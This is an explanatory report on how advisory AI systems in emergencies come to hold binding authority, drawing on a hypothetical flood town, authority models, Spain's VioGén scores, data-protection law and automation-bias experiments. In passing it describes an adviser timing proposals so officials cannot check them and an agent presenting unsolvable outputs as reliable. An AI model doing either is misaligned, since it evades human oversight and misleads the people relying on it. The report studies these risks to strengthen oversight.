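# How advisory AI systems come to make binding decisions in emergencies

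## What it means for an advisory AI system to gain binding authority

An advisory AI system gives its output to a person who, at least formally, decides whether to accept it. Governments and emergency services use such systems to forecast floods, map damage from satellite images, help handle emergency calls and draft situation reports. In an emergency, the output can become binding if officials stop rejecting it, a legislature attaches duties and penalties to it, or engineers connect it directly to a siren or a gate. Few researchers have written directly about how this happens, whether people get the authority back afterwards, or whether the process could end in catastrophe, so much of the evidence comes from older, simpler software and from emergency law.

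A decision settles what people will do, for instance whether to evacuate a district or leave everyone at home. Enforcement makes people comply, through a fine, a locked gate or force. Different people can decide and enforce, as when a mayor orders an evacuation and the police carry it out. An AI system has binding authority when its output settles what must be done, by law or in fact, unless someone reverses it. Because a binding output can still be reversed, it matters greatly who can reverse it, how fast, and whether that person knows there is anything to reverse.

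The word "emergency" has an everyday sense and a legal one. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), an evidence review that a consortium of European science academies wrote for the European Commission, defines an emergency as an imminent, serious situation requiring immediate action. Emergencies tend to recur, so professionals can prepare for each type. The review defines a crisis as a severe threat to a society's basic values or functioning that requires an immediate response under deep uncertainty. An AI system trained on past floods can use that training in the next flood, but it has much less relevant training for a situation without precedent. In law, an emergency exists when the authorities declare it or judge that it exists, so a flood that is an emergency for the fire brigade may not be a legal one. Emergency powers are powers that exist or expand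 only while the legal emergency lasts.

Having the right to decide is also different from controlling the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, called the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their example, the president of a country has real authority over only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. They had human decision-makers and human advisers in mind, but the distinction still applies when the adviser is software.

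### Five steps and one flood

Advice can become binding authority in five steps. The system first informs, then recommends. Next, its recommendation becomes the default unless someone objects. Then its output has legal force, and finally the system carries out the measure itself. A hypothetical town illustrates these changes. The town lies behind a five-metre levee, and 4,000 people live in its low-lying district. Only the mayor may order an evacuation. A forecasting system monitors the river gauges and rainfall radar.

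At first, the system only provides information. At nine in the evening, it shows that the river will probably reach 5.2 metres by three in the morning. The mayor rings the duty engineer, asks whether the upstream gauge is malfunctioning again, and decides whether to evacuate the area. No evacuation order exists unless she signs one.

Then a software update adds a line to the screen recommending that the low district evacuate by midnight. The law and the mayor's way of stopping the order haven't changed. But the town's records now contain a timestamped recommendation, and if she ignores it and the levee fails, she will have to explain why.

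The council, worried about a night when nobody can reach the mayor, next adopts a default under which the recommendation goes out as an order in her name after thirty minutes unless she or her deputy objects. If neither responds, an evacuation now goes ahead, which it wouldn't have before. To stop it, one of them has to be awake, see the notice, decide and press a button within half an hour. The mayor still has the formal authority, but the system has the real authority on any night when she isn't watching the screen, and perhaps on some nights when she is.

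A law can also make an advisory system's output binding. Suppose the council passes an ordinance that requires residents of the low district to leave whenever the system forecasts a better than even chance of the river topping five metres, and allows the police to fine anyone who stays. The mayor can lift this duty only if the ordinance lets her waive it. Otherwise, someone has to find a judge or convene the council, even late at night. An engineer could also end the duty by correcting a faulty gauge, if the correction changed the forecast enough. The engineer would then have more practical influence over the evacuation than a mayor with no power to waive the duty. People still enforce the duty, though, and a police sergeant who thinks the forecast is absurd can delay enforcement.

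At the last step, the flood system carries out the evacuation without a sergeant in between. It sends the alerts, sets the traffic lights for outbound cars, lowers barriers on the roads into the district and fines cars still parked there. The mayor may have full legal power to cancel the order, but cancelling it might not raise the barriers. For that she needs someone with access to the software, or someone at the roadside with a key, before 4,000 people have driven off in the dark. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) separates permission, which blocks actions a system must not take, from authority, which ensures that the right person exercises informed judgement before a consequential action. The town could have permitted everything the flood system does without anyone having judged that evacuating that night was a good idea.

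Organisations can take these steps in a different order, and without an emergency. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces two Dutch cases. In one, the officials who awarded student grants originally had very wide discretion. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. In the mid-1960s the office began using computers to store records and print decisions. Automating one stage of the work required the office to standardise the stages before it, and by the early 1980s the officials could do little except accept or reject what the computer proposed, though they were still formally responsible for each assessment. The law changed only in 1986, when a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in detail. After that, the computer made the decisions without the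 officials, and a person looked at a case only if the student objected.

In 1990 the Netherlands moved ordinary traffic offences from criminal to administrative law and introduced a large information system. Cameras photographed number plates, police clerks entered the data, and a central agency's computers turned the files into fines without human intervention. Under the new rules, prosecutors could no longer reduce the fine for a driver who proved that a road sign had been missing. Bovens and Zouridis attribute both the legal and the technical change to the number of cases, centralised organisation, rules that suit a computer, and managers who wanted efficiency. A system that gains authority during a flood or an epidemic might therefore have gained some of it without the emergency, though more slowly.

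Engineers have scales for how much a machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far, because automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. SAPEA uses three arrangements: a person in the loop, who must approve each action; a person on the loop, who supervises and can intervene; and a person out of the loop. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) sets out five levels for software agents that make crisis maps, from an agent that fetches satellite images on request to one that acts without approval. All of these describe how people and machines divide the work, but they leave out the law, which can make even a modest tool binding. A flood map that an analyst has checked line by line sits low on any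 such scale, yet an ordinance could oblige everyone inside the mapped flood area to leave.

### What AI does in crisis management now

Most AI in emergency management provides information, and some of it recommends actions. SAPEA lists weather forecasting and satellite image analysis as established uses, and classes partly autonomous decision-support systems as experimental. SAPEA judges that AI does best at data-heavy tasks in frequent hazards such as floods, wildfires and droughts, and worse where the situation is new or local knowledge matters. It advises against using AI for decisions that involve moral trade-offs. Emergency managers increasingly use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as a "co-pilot" for crisis communication and resource allocation, though SAPEA calls the literature on this sparse. Evacuation researchers use these models too, and *An LLM-powered Agent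 Framework for Heterogeneous Evacuation Behavior Modeling* (2026) has them simulate people fleeing a moving threat in a public square.

SAPEA's fullest example of decision support is the 2015 Nepal earthquake, where the response organisation Rescue Global used software from a British research project called ORCHID. The software sorted unverified reports and combined them with satellite images. When time was short, responders took a first plan from the software, refined it themselves, and used the software to check whether the plan's assumptions still held. The software only made recommendations, but this process slightly favoured its plan because amending a draft is easier than discarding it. SAPEA credits the deployment with helping to save lives but gives no number, and Nick Jennings, a member of the review's working group, helped develop the idea behind it, so the claim warrants some caution.

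A few tools already go further. SAPEA mentions some that send alerts when readings meet preset criteria, and during the pandemic some phone apps reported people for breaking quarantine.

The evidence so far supports using the newer language-model agents for little more than assistance. Angelidis and colleagues reviewed twelve benchmark studies of agents that work with maps and satellite data. One repeated its runs, three included questions that had no answer, and none measured whether an agent's confidence matched its accuracy. On one benchmark, GPT-4o chose the right tool at 67.7% of steps but reached the right final answer on only 9.8% of the queries about optical images. On another, the gap between the best agent and an expert's sequence of steps grew from 7 percentage points on tasks of two or three steps to 56 points on tasks of eleven or more. On a third, Claude Sonnet 4 did best on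 the solvable tasks but turned down only 17% of the unsolvable ones, compared with 90% for o4-mini. A flood-mapping agent that failed to turn down unsolvable tasks would present a map of a valley as reliable even when cloud hid the ground.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well score higher. The twelve studies were also selected by researchers arguing for a position. But better models would not make up for the missing tests. Angelidis and colleagues found no published study that ran such an agent on the records of past emergencies, or silently alongside analysts during a live one, and they conclude that only assistive roles are justified for now.

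European law sets some limits, though they may be looser than they first appear. SAPEA reads Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as ruling out fully autonomous decisions in high-risk uses, which include dispatching emergency services. The Act's duties for such uses do not yet apply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes the article as requiring that a person can understand and monitor the system and can intervene or interrupt it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. This is a weaker requirement than human approval of each decision, so the invented town's thirty-minute default would probably pass. SAPEA also notes that the high-risk list does not currently cover general early-warning tools unless they directly affect dispatch or public benefits and services.

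### Powers through AI and powers over AI

A government can also use emergency powers on AI itself, for example by ordering a company to shut down a model. That order falls on the developer or operator, and officials decide its content. When a government exercises emergency powers through AI, which is the subject here, the order falls on residents, drivers or patients, and a system's output determines some or all of what they must do. The two overlap once the flood system lowers its own barriers, because the power to switch it off may then be the only quick way to stop the evacuation. Using that power is risky if the town no longer has sirens and wardens to fall back on.

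### Evidence from simpler systems

SAPEA's definition of AI excludes fixed rule-based systems that do not learn, which rules out much of the best-documented software in this field. These systems are still evidence, because binding authority depends mostly on the rules and equipment around a system. The Dutch grant officials lost control to computers that could not learn, and the town's mayor would lose control through the same procedure, ordinance and wiring whether the forecasting model was a neural network or a table of river heights.

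The quarantine apps in Poland and Ukraine asked people to prove they were at home by sending a selfie with their location, and Ukraine's app allowed as little as fifteen minutes. These apps are a mixed case, because recognising a face takes some AI but a simple rule is enough to treat a missed selfie as a violation. SAPEA describes crashes, delays and many false automatic reports of violations, which led to checks in person.

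The comparison weakens in several places. A council can read a fixed rule in advance and debate whether five metres is the right threshold, but it cannot read in advance what a system that makes its own plans will propose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that AI systems could use outside tools, carry out long sequences of actions and work across many domains, and that essential institutions sharing the same models may fail at the same time. The paper is a conceptual analysis and does not measure probabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki also caution that delegation alone is not a permanent loss of control, since people may keep effective decision rights, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

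Emergencies also involve a different kind of work. Bovens and Zouridis found that laws with an if/then structure are easy to put into software, while laws that list interests for an official to weigh are not. They left open whether non-routine work such as policing would be automated as the grants office had been. Many emergency decisions require weighing interests. A language model can produce something that reads like a careful weighing, which may remove an obstacle that limited older software, though this is an inference that nobody seems to have tested. A Dutch driver could also contest a fine after it arrived, but an appeal against an evacuation is of little use after people have left.

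The simple cases are probably a fairly good guide to how officials would behave and how the law would work with a planning system. They likely understate how widely such a system could act and how hard its actions would be to predict. They may overstate the danger in one respect, because a legislature will more readily attach a fine to a threshold that anyone can check against a gauge than to the output of a model that might give a different answer if run again.

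## When officials cannot in practice refuse the advice

The mayor keeps all her legal powers when the town's software recommends an evacuation. But to refuse sensibly, she needs a reason to think the system is wrong and enough time to find one. Without these she can still refuse, but she would be guessing, and approving the recommendation is usually the better guess. Advice can therefore be binding in practice even for officials who are diligent and willing to question a computer.

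### The arithmetic of approval

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an official holds formal authority and an adviser proposes projects to her. At least three projects are available. They all look the same until somebody studies them, and some are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The official learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the adviser does so with probability e. If the official knows, she picks her own favourite. If only the adviser knows, he proposes his favourite and she approves it because she knows of nothing better. If neither knows, no project goes ahead. The adviser therefore decides with probability (1 − E)e.

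Suppose e is 0.8 and a crisis cuts E from 0.6 to 0.1. These values are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Who settles the matter | Normal times (E = 0.6) | Crisis (E = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| The official, from her own knowledge | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| The adviser, through her approval | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Nobody, because neither knows enough | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The adviser is no better informed in the crisis than before. His share of the decisions more than doubles because the official knows less.

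Having to make several decisions at once can cause a drop that steep. In a version of the model with several subordinates, the official's burden of effort depends on the total attention she gives all of them. If she had enough attention for E = 0.6 on one decision and now faces six equally important ones, she has enough for only 0.1 on each. A mayor might call the duty engineer about the upstream gauge when one district is threatened, but she probably won't when six are.

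How much the official studies also depends on how far she trusts the adviser. In Aghion and Tirole's model, her favourite project is worth B to her, and she can expect a share α of that if the adviser gets his way. If his favourite project always serves her as well as her own, α is 1. She studies until the marginal cost reaches (1 − αe)B, where e is the probability that the adviser learns what the projects are worth. With α = 0.9, raising e from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the marginal value of study from 0.55B to 0.19B, or by about two thirds. A more capable adviser therefore gains authority both because he has more to propose and because she has less reason to check him. The same should hold for a more accurate AI system.

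Whether this hurts the official depends on α. In the invented example, before subtracting anything for her own effort, she can expect 0.92 of her best result in normal times and 0.82 in the crisis if α is 1. If α is 0.5, she can expect 0.76 and 0.46. α can be below 1 even if the software has no desires. If its designers tuned a flood system to miss as few floods as possible, it will recommend more evacuations than would a mayor who also worries about moving hospital patients at night.

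Deadlines can also lead an official to approve a proposal without checking it. In another version of the model, the official starts checking only once the proposal arrives, and each hour of checking delays the benefit, which ends at a fixed time. If she values early and late benefits equally, she approves without checking when α/(1 − α) is at least hT, where T is the number of hours left and h is the initial hourly rate at which checking would find the answer. With α = 0.8 and h = 1, she approves any proposal unread if four hours or less remain. The mayor has six hours between the forecast and the flood, so she would check for at most two. Aghion and Tirole add that an adviser whose aims differ from the official's might hold back his proposal until she has no time to examine it. A slow data feed could unintentionally have the same effect.

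### Where the model stops fitting

The official approves so readily because Aghion and Tirole assume that α is above zero, which means the adviser's favourite project is worth something to her, though it may be worth less than her own. They also consider a case in which one of the serious candidates would harm her. She can then withhold approval until the adviser rules that project out, as long as he can give her evidence that she can verify at once. A gauge reading qualifies if the duty engineer can confirm it by phone, but a flood probability from a neural network mostly doesn't, because the mayor would need another model or a good deal of time to confirm it.

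The model also assumes that doing nothing has a value of zero, which is reasonable for a company that declines to launch a product. This fits emergencies badly, because in a flood doing nothing may be the worst choice available. If inaction would cause a loss of L, an official who knows nothing should accept any proposal whose expected value is above −L, including some she would reject on an ordinary day. A crisis can therefore make both good and poor advisers harder to refuse. This goes beyond what Aghion and Tirole wrote, but it follows from their reasoning.

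In Aghion and Tirole's model, a human subordinate works harder when his boss is less likely to overrule him, so an organisation that loses some control gains initiative in return. They therefore conclude that the best-run organisations always operate with some overload. Software doesn't offer the same benefit, because a forecasting program's work doesn't improve when the mayor is busy. Its vendor might invest more if customers rarely reject its output, but that effect would be slow and indirect, and the town would have less control in the meantime.

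Refusing advice also places a burden on the official. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the adviser starts work without approval and the official can stop him only by taking on some burden herself. She then steps in only when the damage would outweigh that burden, so smaller mistakes go through even if she notices them. The town's thirty-minute default works like this. Blame for ignoring a recorded recommendation would add to the burden.

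### Choosing what the official chooses from

The formula (1 − E)e counts only decisions that the official makes in ignorance. An adviser can also influence informed decisions by choosing which options the official sees. Suppose the town's software offers the mayor an evacuation at ten or at midnight, with the expected traffic and deaths for each. She studies both carefully and picks midnight. If the best plan was to evacuate the care home at once and leave everyone else until the next gauge reading, her care didn't help, because the software never showed her that plan. The model also treats her knowledge as separate from the adviser's. A mayor who learns about the river only from the system's own display may feel well informed but be unable to catch any of its errors.

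In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to large language models. He argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers keep the formal sign-off. Part of that authority belongs to the outside vendor, which trains the model towards values such as safety and honesty before selling it, a process known as alignment. Customers can rewrite the prompts but can't undo this training.

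Park gave language models 20 scenarios with two options each and varied the circumstances to see whether their recommendations would change. He tested Meta's Llama before and after alignment, along with commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Alignment made Llama much less able to change its recommendation, even when the context gave a legitimate reason to, and the commercial models were similarly rigid or more so. In separate ranking tasks, alignment also changed which groups' interests Llama ranked highest.

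Park also calculates how far a model must move before its preferred option changes, using a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. A model that recommends an option in 90% of runs under neutral wording must move at least 0.51 units to stop favouring it. The minimum rises to 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. An official who asks a rigid model the same question five times, describing the crisis differently each time, may mistake five identical answers for confirmation. However, Park's scenarios concern management decisions with financial and stakeholder consequences, so they don't show how these models would behave in a flood. Some rigidity is desirable, because the training that stops a model from changing its recommendation for good reasons also stops it from recommending something dangerous under pressure.

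Advisers can also control decisions by choosing what reaches the official. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, describes a case from Chinese history that began in an emergency. After the An Lushan rebellion, the Tang emperors needed to get military orders to regional commanders quickly. The regular bureaucracy was thorough but slow, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. In time the messengers gained the authority to put some reports ahead of others, which let them determine which problems the emperor treated as urgent, though he kept the final say on everything. Niu compares them to modern software that retrieves and ranks documents and drafts memos. Approving a polished draft takes less effort than checking the records behind it, so it is rational for officials to depend on the draft, and that dependence tends to last.

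The historical part of this argument is more persuasive than the statistical part. Niu compares countries from 2016 to 2024 and finds that those with more capable and more digital governments have fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu reads this as consistent with governments dealing with failures internally before outsiders notice. But capable governments may simply have fewer failures, and a count of public incidents can't distinguish between these explanations.

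According to *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024), software that settles a decision may be only a tool if it applies rules that people wrote in advance, in which case the people who put it in place hold the power. Software that learned its own behaviour, and that works too fast and too widely for its operators to control effectively, perhaps exercises power itself. Under this distinction, a police officer who always accepts a fixed risk formula has handed her decision to whoever chose the formula.

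### Risk scores in Spain

Spanish police have used such a formula for years. VioGén estimates how likely a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner is to be attacked again. An officer answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether the man used a weapon, and the software returns a risk level. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues describe two formulas, one for the first assessment and one for later reviews, both built with classical statistics and without AI. According to the Ministerio del Interior's *Datos estadísticos* (2026), each of the four levels, from low to extreme, carries mandatory protection measures, so the level an officer accepts determines much of the protection the woman receives.

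VioGén's designers meant it to recommend, yet officers keep its automatic result in 95% of cases, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit that worked by reverse engineering. Eticas' longer Spanish report, *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), credits this widely cited figure to work by Jorge Zurita Bayona from 2014, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also traces it to a 2014 study. Zurita Bayona (2013), in *La lucha contra la violencia de género*, gives his post as the State Secretariat for Security, the part of the interior ministry that issues the VioGén protocol.

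The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) also gives about 95%, citing a New York Times finding. This could be a new measurement or the old one repeated. Since 2014, the ministry has added a homicide risk scale and issued new protocols, so the figure is good evidence about police practice up to that year but weaker evidence about practice now.

The 95% figure is also hard to interpret because, according to Martinez and colleagues, an officer can raise a score but can't lower it. The 5% of scores that were changed would therefore all be cases where the officer thought the software was too optimistic. An officer who thinks a score is too high has to leave it alone, and the statistics count her as agreeing. The rule may be a sensible precaution, but it means that some of the 95% reflects the software's restriction and not actual agreement.

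Officers did lower a score in at least one case, which del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes. A woman had reported her husband to Spain's Civil Guard and asked for a protection order. The algorithm rated her risk as low, and the officers reduced the rating to no appreciable risk without further inquiry. The case ended in September 2020, when Spain's National Court ruled against the interior ministry and found the protection the officers gave her deficient. Either the ban on lowering scores came later, or some stations didn't follow it. This override made the decision worse, so a higher override rate wouldn't necessarily mean better judgement.

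Accepting the score can also end badly. In 2022 VioGén rated Lobna Hemid, a woman in Madrid, as low risk. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), the police accepted the rating and she went home without further protection. Her husband left jail the next day and stabbed her to death seven weeks later. The article also credits the system with reducing repeat attacks overall. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, warns against judging VioGén mainly by such killings, which are so rare that any attempt to predict them produces very many false alarms.

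The system is still running. Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) set up a new protocol in January 2025, and police were still assessing cases under it in 2026. VioGén is relevant to today's AI mainly because of the officer's situation, with a heavy caseload, a ready answer on the screen and a duty to protect someone. It is weaker evidence of how people respond to a system that explains its recommendation in fluent prose, since such explanations might make them more critical or less.

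### What a low override rate can hide

A 95% agreement rate does not by itself show how well officers catch the software's errors. At one imaginary police station, the software is right in 95 of 100 cases, and the officers find and correct all five errors. At another, it is right in only 80 cases, and the officers correct five of its twenty errors. Officers at both stations agree with the software 95% of the time, but the second station lets fifteen errors through.

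VioGén could resemble either. In November 2024 it had more than 100,000 active cases, and it rated about 85% of the women as being at little risk. Martínez Garay and her colleagues found that attacks follow in very few of the cases with low ratings, so an officer who agrees with a low rating is usually right. High ratings are less reliable, because many of the women who receive them suffer no further attack, though police protection probably explains part of this. The ministry accepts these false alarms to avoid leaving a woman in danger unprotected.

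A low override rate can have explanations other than good advice or deference. Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from deliberate restraint, in which a superior gives way on small matters to encourage her staff and saves her authority for important ones. They also warn that counting overrulings misses self-censorship, since a subordinate won't propose what he expects his boss to reject. Software developers can do much the same by removing the recommendations that officials used to refuse. The override rate then falls because the developers have adapted the software to the officials' decisions.

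To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need separate override rates for correct and incorrect advice. An officer who uses her own judgment should change wrong scores much more often than right ones, while one who defers will change neither. Researchers can't fully determine from outcomes which scores were wrong, because a patrol outside the house may prevent the attack the software predicted. A cleaner method is to have some officers record their own rating before they see the computer's. In laboratory experiments, researchers also plant errors deliberately, which would be hard to justify in real cases, where women's lives may depend on the rating.

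Software updates offer another test. When the ministry changes the formula, some sets of answers will produce a different level than before. If officers' final ratings on similar cases change with the formula, the formula is driving those ratings. Logs showing how long an officer had the file open and whether she looked at anything beyond the score would also help.

Outsiders can do little of this for VioGén because the ministry publishes so little data. Catalonia is more open about RisCanvi, a tool that estimates the risk that prisoners will reoffend. Its government posts anonymised records online and commissioned an external audit, which it published in 2024. Martínez Garay recommends the same openness for VioGén.

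RisCanvi also shows that advice can bind one official more tightly than another. It identifies low-risk prisoners fairly well but high-risk ones much less well. Its managers seem to conclude, reasonably, that a low score should ease a prisoner's conditions but a high score shouldn't automatically make them stricter. When these decisions come before a court, however, prosecutors tend to give medium and high scores great weight and ignore their limitations. Judges in Spain can likewise consider a VioGén rating when deciding on a protection order or pre-trial detention. Martínez Garay found no sign that they follow it automatically, but warns that its many false alarms, tolerable when they lead to an extra patrol, would be far harder to defend if they led to detention.

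### When the law treats advice as a decision

Laws that restrict automated decisions must distinguish decisions from advice. The simplest test is whether any person takes part. Article 41 of Spain's Law 40/2015 uses this test, and Eticas points out that it covers only systems in which no human intervenes. VioGén therefore falls outside it, even if officers keep 95 of every 100 scores. Eticas also wants the law to require independent audits of highly automated public systems. Martínez Garay found that VioGén and RisCanvi generally comply with Spanish rules on algorithmic tools, in large part because those rules require so little.

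The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks. A bank refused a woman a loan, and when she asked SCHUFA about her score, the company gave her only general information. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. Otherwise, there would be a gap in the protection, because one company calculates the score and another decides on the loan. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, which suggests that banks rarely overrode poor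 scores.

Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, British law now treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A signature alone is unlikely to count as meaningful involvement. Anyone judging whether there was such involvement must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

These tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same office. An official might read every file closely, form her own view and still agree with an excellent system 95% of the time. She would be meaningfully involved in every decision, so the British restrictions probably wouldn't apply. The European test depends on how strongly she draws on the score, and a court that looked mainly at her rate of agreement might conclude that she does so very strongly. The British test is fairer to a careful official, but it requires evidence about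 her work that few agencies collect. The European test is easier to apply from outside the agency.

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 to treat AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with legal, material, binding or significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must take precautions with such systems, including testing them before use and monitoring them afterwards. As in the European ruling, the test is how much the output influences the decision, so a system can still be high-impact even if a human signs off. But the memorandum is an instruction to agencies, and they are the first to judge whether their own systems meet the test.

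The European and British tests belong to data protection law and concern decisions that use data about a person, but the town's flood forecast is about a river. If the mayor ordered a resident out of her house because the system advised it, neither test would be likely to help her, even if the mayor approved the order mechanically. The American guidance doesn't have this limit, because it covers effects on safety as well as rights, but it binds only federal agencies, so it doesn't apply to the town.

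## How danger and time pressure affect reliance on machine advice

An official who knows little about a crisis has good reason to approve what her adviser proposes. But people may also follow a machine's advice when other available evidence contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. It can produce commission errors, in which people act on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The mayor would make a commission error if she evacuated the district on a false forecast that the duty engineer had already questioned. She would make an omission error if the engineer rang to say the river looked high and she went to bed anyway because the screen showed no warning.

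To test whether a crisis makes automation bias worse, experimenters need to give comparable people the same advice, some of it known to be wrong, in crisis and calm conditions. "Crisis" is too broad a term for such a test because it combines danger, which makes mistakes more serious, with time pressure, which limits checking, and a heavy workload, which divides attention. Someone in great danger with an hour to spare might check a forecast more carefully than on a quiet day.

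### Following a robot through smoke

The most striking result comes from Robinette, Li and colleagues' *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. A brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher led each volunteer, usually a college student, to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. Each volunteer then sat behind a closed door with a survey and a magazine article while the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the robot, now lit with red LEDs, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They had entered through a different doorway, marked with exit signs.

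All 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

The researchers then tried worse failures in small exploratory trials. In some, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down. In others, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture in the way. Most people in those trials still didn't leave by the way they had entered. Of the 42 participants in the whole project, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left through the marked exit, Robinette told R&D World for *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016). All 26 participants in the original experiment had followed the robot, so 11 of the 16 in the exploratory trials did. According to the institute, volunteers questioned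 the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency.

Neither account describes a calm comparison group, in which people chose between the robot and the marked exit without smoke or an alarm, so the experiment can't show that the emergency increased deference. Volunteers had already followed a robot into a room because researchers asked them to, and they might have followed it out again without an emergency. The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. Participants could also have reasonably assumed that the building's managers had put the robot there for emergencies, and in the main experiment it did direct them to an exit.

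The sample is also small. All thirteen people who had seen the robot fail followed it, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 75%. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers, who call their evidence preliminary and recommend that robots in dangerous places either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. That advice is good whether or not smoke makes people more trusting.

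### Danger without the smoke

Three of the same researchers came closer to comparing an emergency with a calm situation in online experiments, where danger seemed to make people warier. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes two experiments in which people had to find their way out of a virtual maze and were offered a guide robot. In one, 106 participants could earn a bonus of up to a dollar for getting out quickly. In the other, 129 participants had 60 seconds to escape a building in an emergency and "survived" only if they succeeded. In the first round, 84.9% of the bonus group chose the robot, compared with 69.8% of the emergency group. Many participants in the emergency group explained that they didn't want to trust a machine with their lives.

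The robot then guided them either well or badly, and they chose again whether to use it for a second maze. The table covers people who had used the robot in the first round.

| Robot's performance in the first maze | Chose it again, bonus version | Chose it again, emergency version |
|---|---|---|
| Guided them well | 25 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Guided them badly | 42 of 60 | 31 of 60 |

In the emergency version, people paid much more attention to how well the robot had performed. Bad guidance made little difference to those playing for a bonus, and several of them stayed with the robot out of curiosity even though they said they didn't trust it. However, these were separate experiments that also differed in the robot's appearance, the instructions and the timer. Participants in the emergency version sat at home and pretended to be in danger, although some wrote that they had felt real pressure.

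Two differences between the studies may explain why everyone followed the robot in 2016. The online participants decided before each maze, on a screen that offered a clear choice, and they had seen the robot fail at the same task it was about to repeat. The volunteers in the smoke had seen the robot fail at a different task, finding a meeting room, and they made their choice with it in front of them, lit up and pointing. People may find it easier to decline a machine's help in advance than to walk away from a machine that is already directing them.

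Nayyar and Wagner, in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, reproduced more of the 2016 procedure online, with 480 participants and a 40-second timer. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, sometimes by a roundabout route, and an emergency followed. When the robot then led the way to an exit, 75% followed it if it had made no mistake earlier, and 60% if it had. A crowd running the other way reduced these figures to 45% and 12%. When stationary robots pointed from one corridor to the next instead, at most 27% followed their directions without a crowd, and hardly anyone did with one. Mistakes reduced following in every condition except stationary robots with a crowd. Nayyar and Wagner caution that people may act differently in real evacuations, but their results suggest that every volunteer obeyed in 2016 partly because each was alone with a robot and had nobody else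 to copy.

### Simulated decisions to kill

People will also give up a correct judgement when a machine disagrees at random. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, using two experiments framed as drone warfare. Participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked as containing either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which it contained. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants decided again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children.

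In the first experiment, with 135 people in a university laboratory, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67.3%. When the robot agreed, almost nobody changed their mind. After the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. The robot's appearance mattered little, and participants still reversed 65.1% of the time when a machine showed its opinion only in a text box.

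Participants who deferred to the robot were less confident in their initial answers. In the laboratory, their initial confidence averaged 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their own answers. The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than they were. Deferring to a better-qualified adviser is sensible, but they were mistaken to believe, without any evidence, that the robot was better qualified. They had little chance to correct this belief because the researchers never told them which answers were right.

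These experiments model grave decisions under uncertainty, as Holbrook and colleagues intended, but don't measure the effect of crisis conditions. Participants could take as long as they liked over the ambiguous image, and no group made the same judgements with lower stakes. The researchers acknowledge that the task wasn't particularly stressful and say that future studies should use people with relevant expertise.

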